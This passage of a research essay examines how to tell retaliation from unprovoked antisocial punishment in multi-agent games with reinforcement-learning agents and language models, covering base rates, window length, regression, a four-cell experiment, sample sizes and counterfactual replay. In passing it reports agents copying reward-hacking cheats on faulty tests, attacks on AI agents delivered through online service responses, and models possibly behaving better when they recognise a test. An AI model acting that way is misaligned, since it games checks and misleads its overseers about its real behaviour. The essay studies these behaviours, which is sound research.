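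The error can also run in the opposite direction and could hide real retaliation. If aggressive agents harm others 30 percent of the time and receive harm 10 percent of the time, while peaceful agents harm others 5 percent of the time and receive harm 60 percent, then harm follows harm in 9 percent of cases and follows its absence in 22 percent, for a score of about −14 points.

Economists have long known this problem from studies of work and unemployment. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls it "spurious state dependence" and illustrates it with urns. Each person has an urn with a different mix of red and black balls, and repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back. People who have drawn red before are more likely to draw red again because they tend to have urns with more red balls, even though no draw changes an urn. In the same way, receiving punishment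 may reveal that an agent is a free rider without changing what it does.

Real and spurious effects can also occur together. Heckman found that among married women beyond their childbearing years, earlier employment did affect current employment, but methods that didn't properly account for differences between the women greatly overstated the effect. A positive retaliation score may likewise include some real retaliation, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

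Heckman describes another urn scheme in which everyone starts with the same mix, and the contents then change at random, whatever people draw. Past draws still help predict later ones, though less so as time passes. Something similar happens to learning agents during training. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents punished at random in about 44 percent of decisions at the start and about 10 percent at the end. If a researcher pooled equal amounts of data from the two periods, these random moves alone would produce punishment 38 percent of the time after a punishment and 23 percent of the time after none. Yet the agents couldn't have been retaliating, because the punishing network received no information about earlier punishment.

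Data from the online game *Pardus* show how hard it is to interpret a large gap in real behaviour. In *Emergence of good conduct, scaling and Zipf laws in human behavioral sequences*, Thurner, Szell and Sinatra (2011) analysed the actions of the game's 1,758 most active players over 1,238 days. Hostile actions included attacking someone, putting a bounty on them or declaring them an enemy. When a player acted straight after receiving an action, the probability of a hostile act was 0.27 if the received action was hostile and 0.02 if it was friendly.

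Some of that gap is probably due to revenge, but the players also differed greatly in how hostile they were. Their scores, from −1 (entirely hostile) to 1 (entirely friendly), had a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.01 in a simulation where everyone was equally likely to be friendly. If hostile players mostly dealt with one another, some of the gap would appear even without revenge.

Messages also lower the second probability, because they count as friendly, they made up about 83 percent of all actions, and people tend to answer them with more messages. Thurner and colleagues compared the results with randomly reshuffled sequences, in which the probability of a hostile act was 0.10, the same as the overall share of hostile actions. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from differences between players.

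### When the actor hits someone else

The simplest version of the metric doesn't depend on whom the actor harms. If A punishes D and D then punishes B, D's act counts as retaliation even though B did nothing to D. The Pardus figures have the same limitation, because they include players who received a hostile act from one person and then attacked another.

Suppose one member of a group of four punishes D, who then punishes another member at random. D will punish the original punisher a third of the time, but D's punishment will always count as retaliation. In a group of twelve, such as those in Kuběna's experiment, D would punish the original punisher only one time in eleven.

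Members of larger groups are also provoked more often. If each member has a 5 percent chance of harming any other member in a given round, the chance that at least one other member harmed D in the last round is 14 percent in a group of four and 43 percent in a group of twelve. If D picks targets without regard to these harms, 43 percent of D's acts in the larger group will count as retaliation, but only 5 percent will hit somebody who had just harmed D.

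A stricter version counts an act as retaliation only if the target had harmed the actor. This removes the coincidences but creates a new error when players don't know who harmed them, as in the game Herrmann used. If D wants revenge and has to guess among three equally generous contributors, two-thirds of D's attempts will hit the wrong person. The stricter version would count those attempts as first strikes, although D would not have made them without the earlier punishment.

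Neither version controls for contributions, unlike Herrmann's test for revenge. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* correlates the amounts of punishment received and dealt instead of using a yes-or-no label, but it doesn't control for contributions either.

### When the window is too long or too short

A window of one round makes sense when players move in turns or rounds. In a grid world, an agent may need many steps to find the agent that hit it, catch up with it and aim. A hit can also have a lasting effect. In the environments that Vinitsky and colleagues built, a hit marks the target, which loses 10 points if it is hit again within 50 steps. A researcher studying revenge in such a game has good reason to choose a long window.

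But the longer the window, the more likely it is to contain an unrelated harm. If an agent has a chance p of suffering harm at each step, independently of everything else, the share of its unprovoked acts that look provoked is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

| Window, in steps | 2 percent chance of harm per step | 10 percent chance of harm per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
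| 20 | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

With a 10 percent chance of harm per step and a ten-step window, about two-thirds of the acts of an agent that never retaliates count as retaliation. With a 50-step window, almost all of them do.

The retaliation score is less vulnerable to this error than the labels are. An agent that attacks at a constant rate attacks equally often with and without a recent harm, so its score stays at zero however long the window is. But a long window makes the score too low for agents that do retaliate. Suppose an agent attacks with probability 0.5 in the step after it is harmed and 0.05 at all other times, again with a 10 percent chance of harm per step. With a one-step window, its score is 45 points, and 53 percent of its attacks count as retaliation. With a ten-step window, its score falls to 7 points, but 82 percent of its attacks count as retaliation. A researcher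 using the longer window could therefore conclude from the score that the agent hardly responds to provocation, or from the labels that most of its attacks are responses to provocation.

A short window is misleading when agents keep retaliating for old defections. Grim Trigger, a classical strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, never defects first, but once its partner defects, it defects for the rest of the game. If it plays 100 rounds against a partner that defects at random 10 percent of the time, it will usually defect for most of the game, and most of those defections will follow its partner's cooperative moves. By Fontana's definition, its expected troublemaking score is about 90 percent.

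This may have affected one published result. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 3 rarely defected first but remained highly troublemaking unless its opponent always cooperated, and that Grim Trigger described its play better than the other strategies they considered. Its apparently unprovoked defections could therefore be responses to a betrayal many rounds earlier. But the model saw only the last ten rounds, so it could also have kept defecting because its own recent defections were in the prompt.

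### Retaliatory and antisocial at once

Even a perfect measure of retaliation wouldn't show whether punishment was antisocial, because that depends on contributions rather than causes. Any combination is possible:

| | Response to an earlier harm | No earlier harm |
|---|---|---|
| Target contributed less than the punisher | A punishes D because D punished A | A punishes D for giving nothing |
| Target contributed at least as much as the punisher | D punishes A because A punished D | D punishes A in the first round |

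The confusion usually arises in the bottom left cell, where D's act is both retaliation and antisocial. Calling it retaliation can sound like an excuse, as if A had done something wrong, while calling it antisocial can sound as if D had no reason to act. A study that reports only one of the two labels therefore leaves out part of what happened.

Dasgupta and Musolesi's "unjust" punishment depends only on whether the target cooperated, so it falls on the contribution side of this distinction. A metric conditioned on provocation would measure something else. In the example with two types of agent, if the free riders' targets were cooperators, all 300 of their punishments would be unjust, but the provocation metric would count 180 as retaliations and 120 as first strikes.

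If free riders punish cooperators only in revenge, hiding who punished them or preventing counter-punishment might reduce antisocial punishment. If they would punish cooperators anyway, neither change would remove their motive.

### When the metric works

The metric is most reliable when the experimenter controls the provocations. Fontana's models played against scripted partners that defected at random, with a fixed probability that didn't depend on the model's features or moves. Each model had only one possible target, and every defection was recorded. The difference between a model's defection rate after its partner defected and after its partner cooperated therefore shows how much the partner's latest move affected the model. It leaves out the effect of earlier defections, which is why a player like Grim Trigger scores low.

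Researchers still have to calculate the difference separately for each kind of opponent, as Fontana and colleagues did with their scores. Suppose a model defects 90 percent of the time against an opponent that defects in 80 percent of rounds, and 10 percent of the time against one that defects in 20 percent. It ignores the opponent's latest move within each game. If a researcher combined equal numbers of rounds from the two games, they would find that the model defected after 74 percent of defections and 26 percent of cooperative moves, which looks like retaliation. But the model has only adapted to each opponent's general behaviour and hasn't responded to particular defections.

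Opponents that react to the other player's moves are a greater problem, and many of the 240 strategies in the tournament by Singh and colleagues do this. The best-known, tit-for-tat, copies its opponent's previous move. Suppose a model ignores its opponent and repeats its own last move 80 percent of the time. Against tit-for-tat, it will defect after 68 percent of the opponent's defections and 32 percent of its cooperative moves. The model appears to retaliate because tit-for-tat's defections copy the model's own earlier ones, which the model tends to repeat.

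An experimenter can also insert a single betrayal into a game that is otherwise going well. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose a number, and raising one agent's number lowers the other's profit. In round six, the experimenters set the opponent's number to 5.625, and the agent answered with 5.0. When they cut the opponent's number to 2.5 in the next round, the agent went back to 3.75. Because the experimenters decided when the betrayal happened, the agent's character can't explain the timing.

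It is less clear that the agent meant its response as punishment. Under the paper's profit formula, the most profitable response to 5.625 was about 4.69, so the agent gave up a little profit by choosing 5.0. This fits the paper's explanation that the agent was punishing its opponent. But 5.0 is also what two selfish players would each choose in equilibrium, so the agent may just have stopped cooperating. The experiment shows that the betrayal changed the agent's behaviour, and a provocation-conditioned metric can't establish more than that even under good conditions.

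The first-strike label is also safe in the first round of a game, as long as the agents have no history together. A first-round punishment, like those by Teo's 1.5B and 14B agents, may be a response to free riding, but it cannot be a response to an earlier sanction. By round two, the same behaviour could count as retaliation.

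## Tests that separate retaliation from unprovoked punishment of cooperators

A metric that checks only whether someone recently harmed the agent can count unprovoked punishment as retaliation, largely because its log leaves out contributions and doesn't show whether the target caused the earlier harm. The easiest fix is to record both.

### A fuller log

A researcher can give each harmful act one of six labels by checking whether the target had harmed the actor before, whether the actor was giving less than the target at the time of that earlier harm, and whether the target gives less than the actor now. In the table, an enforcer is someone who punished the actor for giving less, and an attacker is someone who punished the actor for giving as much or more.

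| Earlier harm by this target | Target now gives less than the actor | Target now gives as much or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unprovoked prosocial punishment | Unprovoked antisocial punishment |
| Yes, when the actor gave less | Striking back at an enforcer who now gives less | Striking back at an enforcer who cooperates |
| Yes, when the actor gave as much or more | Striking back at an attacker who gives less | Striking back at an attacker who now cooperates |

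Suppose A, B and C contribute 20 tokens in each of three rounds, D contributes nothing, and everyone can see who punished whom.

| Round | Act | Label from the fuller log | Provocation-conditioned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A punishes D | Unprovoked prosocial punishment | First strike |
| 2 | D punishes A | Striking back at an enforcer who cooperates | Retaliation |
| 2 | D punishes B | Unprovoked antisocial punishment | Retaliation |
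| 3 | B punishes D | Striking back at an attacker who gives less | Retaliation |

The simple metric labels the last three acts the same, although B had done nothing to D before D punished B. The new labels still describe only the order of events, so B may have punished D in round three just because D gave nothing.

The log also needs a row for every chance to punish, including those the agent passed up. D has nine chances in this example. In seven of them, the target had not harmed D. In the other two, the target was A, who had already punished D. D punished once in each group, so the counts are equal, but the rates are 14 percent and 50 percent.

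*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example of how a percentage can mislead without a base rate. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.6 percent of the labelled tasks used the response of an online service to reach the agent, as did 84.9 percent of the successful attacks. The second figure alone would make that route look especially dangerous.

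Researchers should also record whether the actor knew of the earlier punishment and whether it knew who was responsible. Teo's prompts left out the earlier punishment.

### Getting more out of existing logs

A regression can extract more from a log than a difference between two rates can. Each row is one player's chance to punish one other player in one round, and a suitable equation is

points i assigns to j = (i's usual level) + β × (points j assigned to i last round) + γ × (points the others assigned to i last round) + δ × (i's contribution) + θ × (j's contribution)

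The regression gives each agent its own baseline, so it compares each agent with itself. A hostile agent that others often punish therefore no longer appears to retaliate just because it is hostile. The coefficient θ is a targeting slope adjusted for earlier harm.

Working with pairs matters because group totals don't show who received the punishment. Suppose D normally assigns 1 point to each of the others, A then assigns 3 points to D, and D responds by assigning 6 points in total. If D assigns 4 points to A and 1 each to B and C, β is 1 and γ is 0, so D is retaliating against A. If D assigns 2 points to each of them, β and γ are both 1/3, so D has become more aggressive towards everybody.

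Comparing an agent with itself removes only lasting differences between agents, so some confounding remains if an agent's aggression changes during a game or during training. Suppose D becomes hostile for a while and punishes A three rounds in a row. If A punishes D back partway through, D's next punishment will look like retaliation, even though D was already punishing A. Adding D's earlier punishment of A to the equation helps only to the extent that it captures this temporary hostility.

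Controlling for contributions can also hide part of the effect. If A punishes D, D may contribute less and, as a result, punish more people. The regression attributes the extra punishment to D's low contribution, even though A's punishment caused it.

The most serious problem is missing cases. If a group punishes only free riders, its log contains no punished cooperators, and no statistical control can show how one would have responded. Bin Tareaf had the same problem in a bargaining game, where one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. In one version, rejecting an offer earned 40 points. Only offers between 30 and 40 could show whether a model followed the payoffs or a human rule of thumb it had memorised. Seven of nine models never received such an offer, because their partners were copies of themselves that didn't make them. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced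 the partners' offers with a fixed schedule from 10 to 50 points. Only one of the 12 models then set its threshold where the payoffs required.

### Situations where revenge is impossible

If players have no shared history, a punishment in the first round or in a single-round game can't be revenge. Some people still punish cooperators in single-round games. Giving players new partners is a weaker test, because people may carry a grievance over to strangers. With software agents, the experimenter can also erase the agent's memory.

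Teo's first-round slopes provide this kind of test for language models. At least two of the models punished high contributors in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge. To test agents trained by reinforcement learning, a researcher would switch off exploration, clear any memory and play many first rounds. Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation doesn't need these steps, because the punishing network has no record of earlier punishment.

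Punishment in the first round can't be revenge for anything earlier in the current episode, but it can still be a habit shaped by punishment in past episodes. Suppose cooperators punished an agent's free riding throughout its training, and the agent learned that attacking them early made them stop punishing it. It will then attack cooperators in first rounds, even when they have never harmed it or done anything to provoke the attack.

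A bystander who punishes is not retaliating either, because the player they punish has not harmed them. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 4,068 agents based on four language models watched one player divide 30 points with another. Each agent had 10 points and could reduce the divider's earnings to zero at a cost of 0 to 9 points. All four models punished more often than the 1,017 human participants did. People punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment rose sharply between an equal split and a 16–14 split, then stayed about the same.

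The models therefore readily punish without having been wronged. But these results cover only equal or selfish divisions, so they don't show whether a model would punish someone for giving too much.

Tests like these can show that some punishment isn't revenge, but they can't measure how much punishment is revenge. If an agent punishes high contributors 15 percent of the time in first rounds and 25 percent of the time later, the increase could come from revenge or from changes in what everyone contributes.

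### An experiment with four cells

To measure how provocation and the target's contribution each affect punishment, an experimenter has to control both, which is possible with scripted co-players. In a simple version, the tested agent plays two rounds of the standard game with three scripted players. All three contribute 10 tokens in round one. A coin toss decides whether one of them, X, assigns 3 punishment points to the agent, and the agent learns who did it. In round two, another coin toss decides whether X contributes 20 tokens or 0, while the other two contribute 10 again. The experimenter then records whether the agent punishes X.

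A coin toss decides whether X harms the agent, so the agent's character and earlier moves can't explain the provocation. Having X give either 20 or 0 also avoids most disputes about definitions. Nobody can give more than 20, so punishing X for giving 20 is antisocial by Herrmann's definition, whatever the agent gave. Punishing X for giving 0 is prosocial unless the agent also gave 0.

Each pure explanation predicts a different pattern. The rates in this table are invented for illustration:

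| Explanation | X gave 20, no earlier harm | X gave 20, had harmed the agent | X gave 0, no earlier harm | X gave 0, had harmed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Dislike of high contributors | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Norm enforcement | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Indiscriminate harm | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Real agents will probably show a mixture. Suppose the four rates, in the same order, are 10, 30, 40 and 60 percent. Earlier harm raises the punishment rate by 20 percentage points whatever X gave, which is the revenge effect. Giving nothing instead of the full 20 raises it by 30 points, which is norm enforcement. The agent also punishes 10 percent of full contributors who never harmed it.

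The other two scripted players provide a baseline for that 10 percent, because they gave 10 tokens and never harmed the agent. If the agent punishes them 10 percent of the time too, it is punishing people indiscriminately. If it punishes them only 2 percent of the time, it is reacting to X's high contribution, even though it punishes free riders far more. This would be the U-shaped pattern that Kuběna found among people, and comparing only contributions of 20 and 0 tokens would miss it.

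Earlier harm may also increase punishment more at one level of contribution than at another. If it raises the punishment rate from 5 to 45 percent when X gave 0, but only from 5 to 10 percent when X gave 20, the agent retaliates mainly against free riders, which the average effect of 22.5 percentage points would not show.

In an extra condition, the player who harms the agent could be someone other than X. If the agent then punished X more, that would show general aggression rather than revenge against X. The experimenter could also set the agent's round-one contribution to 0 or 20, to see whether it responds differently to being punished for free riding and being punished for contributing.

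X's name and position in the list should vary at random too. When Bin Tareaf changed only the order in which a prompt listed two actions, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

No published study appears to have run this experiment on trained agents, though some have varied one of its two factors. Tang and colleagues report that their reinforcement-learning agents punished defection often and cooperation rarely, and punished less when punishment proved ineffective, but the study doesn't separate partners who had harmed the agent from those who had not.

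The prisoner's dilemma can't separate the two factors. This limits *From Apology to Action* (2026), which studies how language models respond to prisoner's dilemma outcomes that the experimenters control. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) shows that designs with several factors are practical for language models. It combines different games, moral framings, opponents and survival conditions in 32 configurations, but doesn't include earlier harm by the opponent as a factor.

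The study closest in method is about cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Vaid showed them a teammate's cheat and varied only the verdict on it in the team's record. The odds that an agent copied the cheat were 22 times as high when it was recorded as accepted as when it was recorded as rejected, its acceptance was reversed, or no verdict was given. An experiment on retaliation could likewise keep a deduction identical and change only who made it.

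### How many episodes it takes

Suppose an agent punishes 10 percent of full contributors who never harmed it and 20 percent of those who did. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of episodes needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The experiment therefore needs about 200 episodes per cell, or 800 in total. Smaller differences require many more:

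| Rates to tell apart | Episodes per cell |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 |

Many of Vaid's comparisons used 84 agents per cell. That would be enough to distinguish 10 percent from about 26 percent, but not from 20 percent. Testing whether earlier harm matters more for free riders than for cooperators takes roughly twice as many episodes per cell as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because the estimate combines the errors from four cells instead of two.

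The episodes also have to be independent. Decisions within an episode tend to resemble one another, so 20 episodes of ten rounds provide less information than 200 one-round episodes. If the correlation between decisions in the same episode is 0.3, the 200 decisions are equivalent to only 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54, independent ones.

An agent that always takes the action it rates highest will do the same thing in 200 identical episodes, so they amount to a single observation. The experimenter must therefore vary incidental details, such as what the other players contribute. Even then, 200 episodes with one trained network describe only that network. Supporting a claim about a training method requires several networks trained from different random starts; Dasgupta and Musolesi, for example, used 20 runs per condition.

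### Replaying a game without the provocation

The four-cell experiment measures an agent's general tendencies, but a researcher may also want to know whether one particular act was retaliation. If the agents are software, the researcher can test this by saving the game just before D punishes A, removing A's earlier punishment from D's history and replaying D's decision many times. For comparison, the researcher also replays the decision with the history unchanged.

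Suppose D punishes A in 60 of 100 replays with the provocation and in 15 of 100 without it. At most 15 of the 60 punishments would have happened anyway, so at least 45 of them, or 75 percent, depended on the provocation. If the counts were 60 and 58, the provocation would have made little difference, but D's act would still count as retaliation under the simple metric.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should have evidence of this kind. They describe four ways of changing the history, all of which suit punishment games:

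| Change to the history | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair it | Remove A's punishment of D | Whether D was responding to it |
| Change the source | Attribute the same punishment to B | Whether D's response depends on who did it |
| Substitute neutral content of equal length | Report that A assigned D no points | Whether the length of the history matters |
| Insert an event | Add a punishment that never happened | Whether D would retaliate in a peaceful game |

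The edited game has to remain consistent. A's punishment cost D 9 tokens, so a researcher who deletes it from the history has to return those tokens, or D will have a loss with no recorded cause. If the agent stores its own memory of the game, the researcher also has to recompute that memory from the edited history.

Another option is to restart the game from before A's punishment and let it develop without it. This measures all the punishment's effects, including any change in what D contributed. Editing the history just before D's decision measures only the effect of what D remembers. *MACIE* (2025) restarts whole episodes, replacing one agent's actions with those of a baseline policy and letting the other agents respond. To test for retaliation, the baseline would be a version of A that never punishes.

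A saved game with random moves must include the position of the random-number generator, or the restored copy may diverge from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a software environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same save always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saves had left out the generator's position, and once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original. In a punishment game, the same omission could change the co-players' random moves and make a difference in luck look like an effect of the provocation.

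To avoid such errors, *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, first repeats every recorded action and checks that the environment responds exactly as before. It then compares each altered action with a placebo, a replay of the agent's original action.

Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a company's servers. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) notes that these models' answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and recommends reporting how often a replay reproduces the original action. Shah adds that redrawing one decision redraws every later one. A test for revenge can avoid this problem by scoring only D's next decision.

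Researchers have developed replay mainly to find out why agents fail at tasks, and none appear to have used it to test whether punishment in a public goods game was retaliation. The closest experiment is in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a language model repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect in a trust game, and each prompt contained an 80-round history. The researchers replaced the oldest 78 rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, keeping the history at 80 rounds.

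Cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and from 3.4 to 36.3 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 34.8 to 45.4 percent for Mistral-7B. The history's content evidently had a large effect on some models. These increases are weaker evidence of revenge, because the change added friendly rounds as well as removing hostile ones. The two copies were also playing each other, so each may have been responding to the other's improved behaviour.

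### Objections to these tests

Scripted partners may do things the agent never met in training, such as contributing 20 tokens after attacking somebody for no reason, and a neural network's response to unfamiliar input can be arbitrary. Vaid's results suggest that artificial material makes a difference, since agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Experimenters can reduce the problem by building the scripts from moves recorded in ordinary play and reporting how often each of the four situations arose there. If a situation never arose, the result shows how the agent handles something new rather than what it learned to do in training.

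Language models might also recognise the game as a test and behave better than usual. All four cells look equally like a test, so if recognition lowers every rate by the same amount, the differences between cells remain. But a model that never punishes when it suspects a test will show no differences at all, so finding retaliation is more convincing than failing to find it. Bin Tareaf asked models in a separate session whether they recognised the games, and their answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured. Another check is to change the cover story and the names of the moves while keeping the payoffs.

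These tests identify which events lead to punishment, and that is enough to predict behaviour in similar situations, but they don't establish motive. An agent that strikes back may have something like a taste for revenge, or it may have learned that striking back prevents further attacks. If the experimenter announces that round two is the last, striking back can no longer deter later attacks, but an agent could still do it out of habit.

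Asking the agent for its reasons wouldn't show conclusively whether it was retaliating. In the experiments by Liu, Dai and colleagues, language models punished more when they had to report emotions before deciding, so asking can change the behaviour. Liu, Li and colleagues found that some models mentioned past defections in up to about 90 percent of their explanations but still usually cooperated. Vaid regards the experiments that changed only the record as stronger evidence than the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out the causes of their behaviour.

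Calling a player who gives 20 tokens a cooperator assumes that contributing is good for the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use fixed cut-offs, with high contributors giving at least 15 of 20 tokens and free riders at most 5, which makes the labels consistent but doesn't justify the assumption. An experimenter can test whether the assumption matters by repeating the four cells with a wasteful pot like the one Abbink used, where each token returns only 0.8 tokens to the group. An agent that punishes X for giving 20 only in the wasteful game is acting in the group's interest. If an agent punishes X for giving 20 in both games, or for giving nothing in both, its behaviour doesn't depend on whether contributing helps. The agent that punishes giving nothing would appear to enforce cooperation if it were tested in the standard game alone.
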